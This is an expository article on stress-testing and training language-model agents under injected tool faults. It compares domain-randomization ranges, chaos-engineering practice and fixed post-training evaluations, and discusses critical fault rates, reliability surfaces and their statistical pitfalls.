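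The narrow mixture gives the agent almost nothing to learn from, though it looks easier if the trainer measures overall success. Doubling the share of faulty rollouts would lower the overall score without making any individual rollout harder.

Reach does affect difficulty when users share a limited resource, as they did with the pool of threads. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method, lists retry storms among the weaknesses engineers should look for. Suppose a tool can answer 1,000 calls a second and 800 agents are using it. If a brief fault leads each agent to retry three times within a second, the tool receives 2,400 calls and may keep failing. An agent that trains alone never causes this problem, so it could learn that quick retries are harmless.

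### What could trainers borrow?

Agent trainers already use something like a control group when they compare clean and faulty rollouts. ChAP sends both its control users and the users exposed to the fault to newly created servers, so the fault should be the only systematic difference between the groups. In training, clean rollouts could likewise use the same tasks, agent version and injection software as faulty ones, with the faults turned off.

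Adding explicit stop conditions would be a bigger change to ADR. When performance falls below ADR's lower threshold, ADR narrows one range but continues training, even if the agent has developed a serious problem. A trainer could pause the run when clean success falls too far or the agent starts repeating calls, then restore earlier weights, as HORIZON does after a failed attempt to widen its range. In Bench2Robust's runs without a KL penalty, a limit on repetition could have ended training before the repetition rate passed 80%.

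The limit has to allow for noise. If a training step includes 128 clean rollouts and the agent's true success rate is 64%, chance alone will put the measured rate at least 5 points too low in about one step in eight. Averaging over five steps reduces the chance of a false alarm to less than 1%.

Trainers could also control the scope and strength of faults separately. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) describes ChaosEater, a system in which language models plan the experiments and set the two as separate parameters for each fault. NoisyAgent raises both together, but a trainer could keep half the rollouts free of faults and raise only the fault rate in the others.

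### Current advice for deployed agents

*AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, from AWS's June 2026 guidance for agents, recommends running fault experiments at least once a month. For each fault, the team should write down which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. A failed test should block the release of a new version. AWS also recommends game days every three months, when the operations team deliberately causes failures and practices responding to them.

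AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* covers three groups of failures:

- **Components.** A tool returns an error, a request times out or a search comes back empty.
- **Coordination.** Agents lose messages, receive them twice or wait for one another indefinitely.
- **Business processes.** Another team changes a data format, or a required approval arrives late.

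With the last group of failures, the agent can produce a wrong or incomplete result even though every tool works. An error count would not reveal this, so the team has to check the result. AWS advises teams to keep known failures as permanent tests and to add new tests after incidents.

AWS generally advises running fault experiments outside production first, then in production where feasible, but for agents it recommends running them outside production. Netflix's engineers strongly prefer live traffic because no test environment reproduces it exactly. AWS's advice seems sensible for agents that can take lasting actions. If an experiment disables bookmarks, they work again as soon as it ends, but a stop condition cannot reverse a duplicate payment that an agent has already made.

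Microsoft's *Fault Injection Testing* also recommends starting outside production and requiring software to pass fault tests before release. Google's *Environment simulation for evaluations* describes an experimental simulator in the company's agent-development kit that sits between an agent and its tools. When a call's arguments match a pattern, the simulator can return a chosen error or response with a set probability. For example, developers can make refund requests fail without affecting order lookups.

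Researchers are building similar tests for language-model agents, including Gupta's ReliabilityBench, which applies chaos engineering to them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* presents a fault injector whose mix of faults comes from public problem reports on GitHub. People report some kinds of fault more often than others, so the researchers recommend using the injector for stress testing, not to certify that an agent is reliable.

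## Does the range an agent reaches measure its robustness?

The range an agent reaches in training is a rough guide to how much difficulty it can handle, but a poor way to compare agents, because it also depends on how the trainer set the gate, how long training lasted and how lucky the agent was in its boundary tests. Testing the finished agents under fixed conditions is fairer, although a single score from such a test can also be misleading.

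### The case for the range

A boundary is easy to interpret. If the upper boundary for the fault rate has reached 20%, the agent has met a chosen standard at about that rate and has not yet met it at a higher one. Learning this requires no extra tests, because the trainer already uses the same scores to decide whether to move the boundary. In robotics, the range also seemed to predict real-world performance, since OpenAI's policies did better on the real robot hand as their ADR entropy, a measure of the range's width, grew.

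Akkaya and colleagues also used ADR to measure a policy without training it. Their policy trained with hand-tuned ranges had no ADR range, so they froze its weights and let ADR move the boundaries until they settled. The entropy at that point was −0.35, which they treat as an upper bound.

Wider ranges didn't always mean better performance. The middle ADR snapshot had wider ranges than the hand-tuned policy but did only about as well on the real hand. On the Rubik's cube, the XL and XXL policies had entropies of 0.467 and 0.479, so their typical ranges differed in width by about 1%. On the real hand they averaged 17.8 and 26.8 goals over ten trials each. That gap could be partly chance, but the entropies were too close to predict it.

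### What else changes the number?

The range an agent reaches depends partly on the step size, because ADR moves a boundary before testing the new value. Suppose an agent meets the standard up to a fault rate of 8.8%, and the gate never narrows the range. With steps of 1 percentage point, the boundary stops at 9%. With steps of 5 points it stops at 10%, and with steps of 20 points it stops at 20%, although the agent has passed only the test with no faults.

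Training time matters too, because a short run can end before a capable agent reaches its limit.

The entropy also depends on units. A latency range of 0 to 2 seconds has a log width of 0.69 in seconds and 7.6 in milliseconds. Averaging this with the log width of a fault-rate range of 0 to 0.2 gives an entropy of −0.46 if latency is in seconds and 3.0 if it is in milliseconds. Two agents' entropies are comparable only if the trainer used the same units for both.

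Even when the ranges share the same units, their average can hide large differences. An agent that tolerates 10% timeouts and 10% wrong values has the same entropy as one that tolerates 40% timeouts and 2.5% wrong values. If an agent cannot handle any authentication errors, that range has zero width, so its logarithm is minus infinity and so is the average, however well the agent handles other faults. Width is undefined for kinds of fault that have no order. Difficulty levels are no easier to compare, since level 12 in one RLVE environment need not be as hard as level 12 in another.

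### How luck widens a range

Suppose an agent's true success rate at the boundary is 80%, and the gate widens the range if at least 85% of 64 rollouts succeed. The agent needs 55 successes and gets 51 on average. By chance alone, it passes about 15% of the time, and it passes at least once in ten independent checks about 80% of the time. (The usual bell-curve approximation gives 16% and 83%.)

A gate that cannot narrow the range, such as RLVE's, can't undo a widening caused by a lucky pass, and further lucky passes add to the error. Suppose the agent has stopped improving and each step outward lowers its true success rate by 1 percentage point. If the boundary starts where that rate is 85%, it will take about 23 checks on average to reach 79%, and about 44 to reach 77%. The range keeps growing even though the agent isn't improving, but more and more slowly.

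A lower threshold limits this drift. If the boundary also moved inward whenever 75% or fewer of the rollouts succeeded, at a true rate of 80% it would move inward in about 20% of checks and outward in 15%. Larger samples also help. With 240 rollouts, the size of OpenAI's buffer, the chance of a false pass drops to about 3% per check, or 25% over ten checks.

These figures assume that rollouts are independent. Under GRPO, 64 rollouts might be eight attempts at each of eight tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, reports that standard errors that account for repeated attempts can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report. If half the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the standard error in this example rises from 5 points to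 about 11. The agent would then pass about a third of its checks.

### Testing the finished agent

A fixed test after training avoids most of these problems:

1. Freeze the agent's weights and instructions.
2. Choose the tasks, fault rates and limits on retries before looking at any results.
3. Run every agent on the same tasks at every fault rate, including zero.
4. Report the success rate at each fault rate with its margin of error.

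A lucky score can still occur, but it doesn't change the conditions of the next test.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind for Bench2Robust on the 402 shop tasks kept out of training. Each rollout had at most five random faults. The table compares the untrained Qwen3-4B with the full system, which combines training and written advice.

| Fault rate | Untrained model | Full system |
|---|---|---|
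| 5% | 53.2% | 62.2% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 43.8% |

The critical fault rate is the rate at which success drops below a chosen level. With that level set at one half, linear interpolation between the measured points gives a critical rate of about 9% for the untrained model and 30% for the full system. For the untrained model, success falls by 4.2 points between fault rates of 5% and 10% and reaches one half after the first 3.2 points, so the critical rate is 5 + 5 × 3.2/4.2 = 8.8%.

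With 402 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. If all the success rates were 5 points higher or lower, the critical rate would be between 4% and 13% for the untrained model and between 22% and 38% for the full system. The full system clearly tolerates more faults, but its critical rate of 30% is imprecise and comes from one training run and one random seed for the test.

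Training doesn't explain the whole difference. Only the full system had the advice, which helped more than training did when the team tested them separately. The sweep covers only the untrained model and the full system, so it doesn't show how far training alone would move the critical rate.

### The critical rate depends on the test

The critical rates and the size of the improvement both depend on the chosen success level. The estimates in this table use clean success as the value at a fault rate of zero.

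| Required success | Untrained model | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 9% | 30% |
| 45% | 13% | 38% |

The full system tolerates more than six times as many faults at the strictest level but only about three times as many at the loosest.

The critical rate also depends on the cap on faults. Under the tightest limits that Chen and colleagues set on random faults, the full system still completed 52.2% of tasks at a 40% fault rate. With the same agent, the critical rate at one half would therefore be above 40% under those limits.

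Limits on retries can have a similar effect. *AEROS* (2026) describes a robot-control system whose individual skills failed with a probability of 10 to 90%. Its success rate stayed above 99% up to a failure probability of 70% and was 82.3% at 90%, compared with 27.7% for two published methods. The failures at 90% came from a limit of ten new plans per task. The same robot could have scored better with a higher limit, so a fair comparison needs the same limit for every system.

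A test can also require one success or several. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had agents attempt each task three times. Injected errors hardly changed the share of tasks that agents completed at least once, but lowered the share they completed all three times by up to 24 points. This difference follows from how the two shares are calculated. If the chance of success on each attempt falls from 90% to 80%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts falls from 99.9% to 99.2%, while the chance of three successes falls from 73% to 51%. An operator whose customers can try again could accept a higher fault rate than one who needs the agent to work every time.

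### ReliabilityBench's surface

Gupta combines several of these conditions in a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ). R is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. The setting ε controls how much the benchmark rewords the instructions, from simple synonyms to added distractions and paraphrases, and λ controls the faults.

R depends on how an agent's successes are spread over the tasks. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, R for two attempts is 64% (0.8²). If it always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest, R is 80%.

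Gupta defines four fault profiles:

| λ | Calls with a fault | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | Timeouts, slow replies, empty responses |
| 0.2 | 17.5% | Timeouts, temporary rate limits, partial responses, schema changes, stale data |
| 0.3 | 27.5% | Timeouts, dropped connections, permanent rate limits, partial responses, schema changes, cascading failures |

λ is not a simple scale, because the kinds of fault change along with the rate. Timeouts affect 4.4% of calls at λ = 0.2 but 4.1% at 0.3, and stale data appear only at 0.2. An agent that handles everything except stale data would do worse under the medium profile than under the heavy one.

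The experiments measured the surface at only two fault levels (0 and 0.2) and three levels of rewording, with two attempts at each of 20 tasks. Gupta compared two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%), a difference that could be due to chance.

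The 96.9% baseline for Gemini 2.0 Flash is also ambiguous. Gupta describes it both as the score with no faults and no rewording and as the score without rewording across both fault levels. Only the second description fits the number of attempts, since 96.9% is 155 out of 160 and each single condition had 80.

Gupta defines a critical threshold as the point (k, ε, λ) where R drops below an acceptable level. A surface usually has many such points, because an agent may tolerate more faults when the instructions are clear. An operator therefore has to choose the number of attempts and the amount of rewording before looking up a critical λ. The experiments used only two fault levels, so they can't show whether success falls steadily or suddenly as faults increase.

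The surface volume, another summary, adds up R over all values of ε and λ from 0 to 1. Gupta reports volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion but tested no values of ε or λ above 0.2, so these figures are probably averages over the tested conditions.

### One rate, an average or the whole surface?

Dividing the area under a curve of success against fault rate by the width of the range gives the average success rate over that range. For fault rates from 5% to 40%, Chen and colleagues' results give averages of about 36% for the untrained model and 54% for the full system, a gap of 18.5 points. That average gives severe fault rates as much weight as mild ones. For an operator whose tools fail on 5 to 10% of calls, the averages are 51% and 62%, so the gap is only 11 points.

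Two very different agents can also have the same average success. Suppose agent A's success falls in a straight line from 90% with no faults to 20% at a 40% fault rate, while agent B's falls in a straight line from 60% to 50% over the same range. Both average 55%. The critical rate at one half, where success drops to 50%, is 23% for A and 40% for B, but A is better whenever the fault rate is below 20%.

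| Summary | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical fault rate | Checking one known requirement | Ignores the rest of the curve |
| Area under the curve | Comparing agents over a range of fault rates | Depends on the range and the weights |
| Whole surface | Finding harmful combinations | Takes many rollouts and may not rank agents |

The whole surface gives the most information, but testing five fault rates and three levels of rewording, with three attempts at each of 402 tasks, takes 18,090 rollouts per agent. A curve with five fault rates and one attempt per task takes 2,010. The curve is a reasonable compromise for most comparisons, as long as it covers the fault rates the operator expects.

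Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also argue against relying on one number. They propose twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They combine some of these into an overall score but exclude safety, because a good average could hide rare, catastrophic harm.

### What the comparison needs

Any measure of robustness should be reported alongside performance without faults. Rabanser and colleagues measure fault robustness as success with faults divided by success without them, capped at 1. On Chen and colleagues' phone-company tasks, faults reduced Qwen3-4B's success from 21.1% to 19.3%, a ratio of 0.91, and GLM-4.7's from 89.5% to 68.4%, a ratio of 0.76. Qwen3-4B looks more robust by this measure, but GLM-4.7 completed more than three times as many tasks under faults.

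The task set also has to stay the same. At the same 40% fault rate, GLM-4.7 completed 29.8% of the benchmark's shop tasks, so its critical rate at one half is above 40% for the phone company and below 40% for the shop. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), success at activating a customer's account fell from 92% at the low fault level to 64% at the high one, while success at an invoice task fell from 100% to 96%. If a trainer adds easier tasks during training, the boundary can move outward even if the agent hasn't improved.

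The fault generator should stay fixed too. Wang and colleagues fixed the noise generator's instructions for AgentNoiseBench in advance and used them for every agent. During ADR training, by contrast, each agent's own scores determine which conditions it faces next.

Finally, the test should include kinds of fault that the agent never met in training. Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault affected how agents failed more than the choice of model did, so how well an agent handles timeouts may not predict how well it handles missing data. Bench2Robust's sweep used the same nine kinds of fault as its training, so its critical rates apply only to familiar faults. A trainer could leave stale values out of training and test them separately, but rewording a server error used in training would not be a fair test of unfamiliar faults. Some transfer is possible, since ToolRL-DR improved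 recovery from runtime errors without training on them.

Scoring also has to be consistent for unfamiliar faults. Kaynar and colleagues had two language models classify the agents' behavior, and the models agreed only moderately (0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement on the same runs rose to 0.91 when the models compared the agents' answers with known correct answers.
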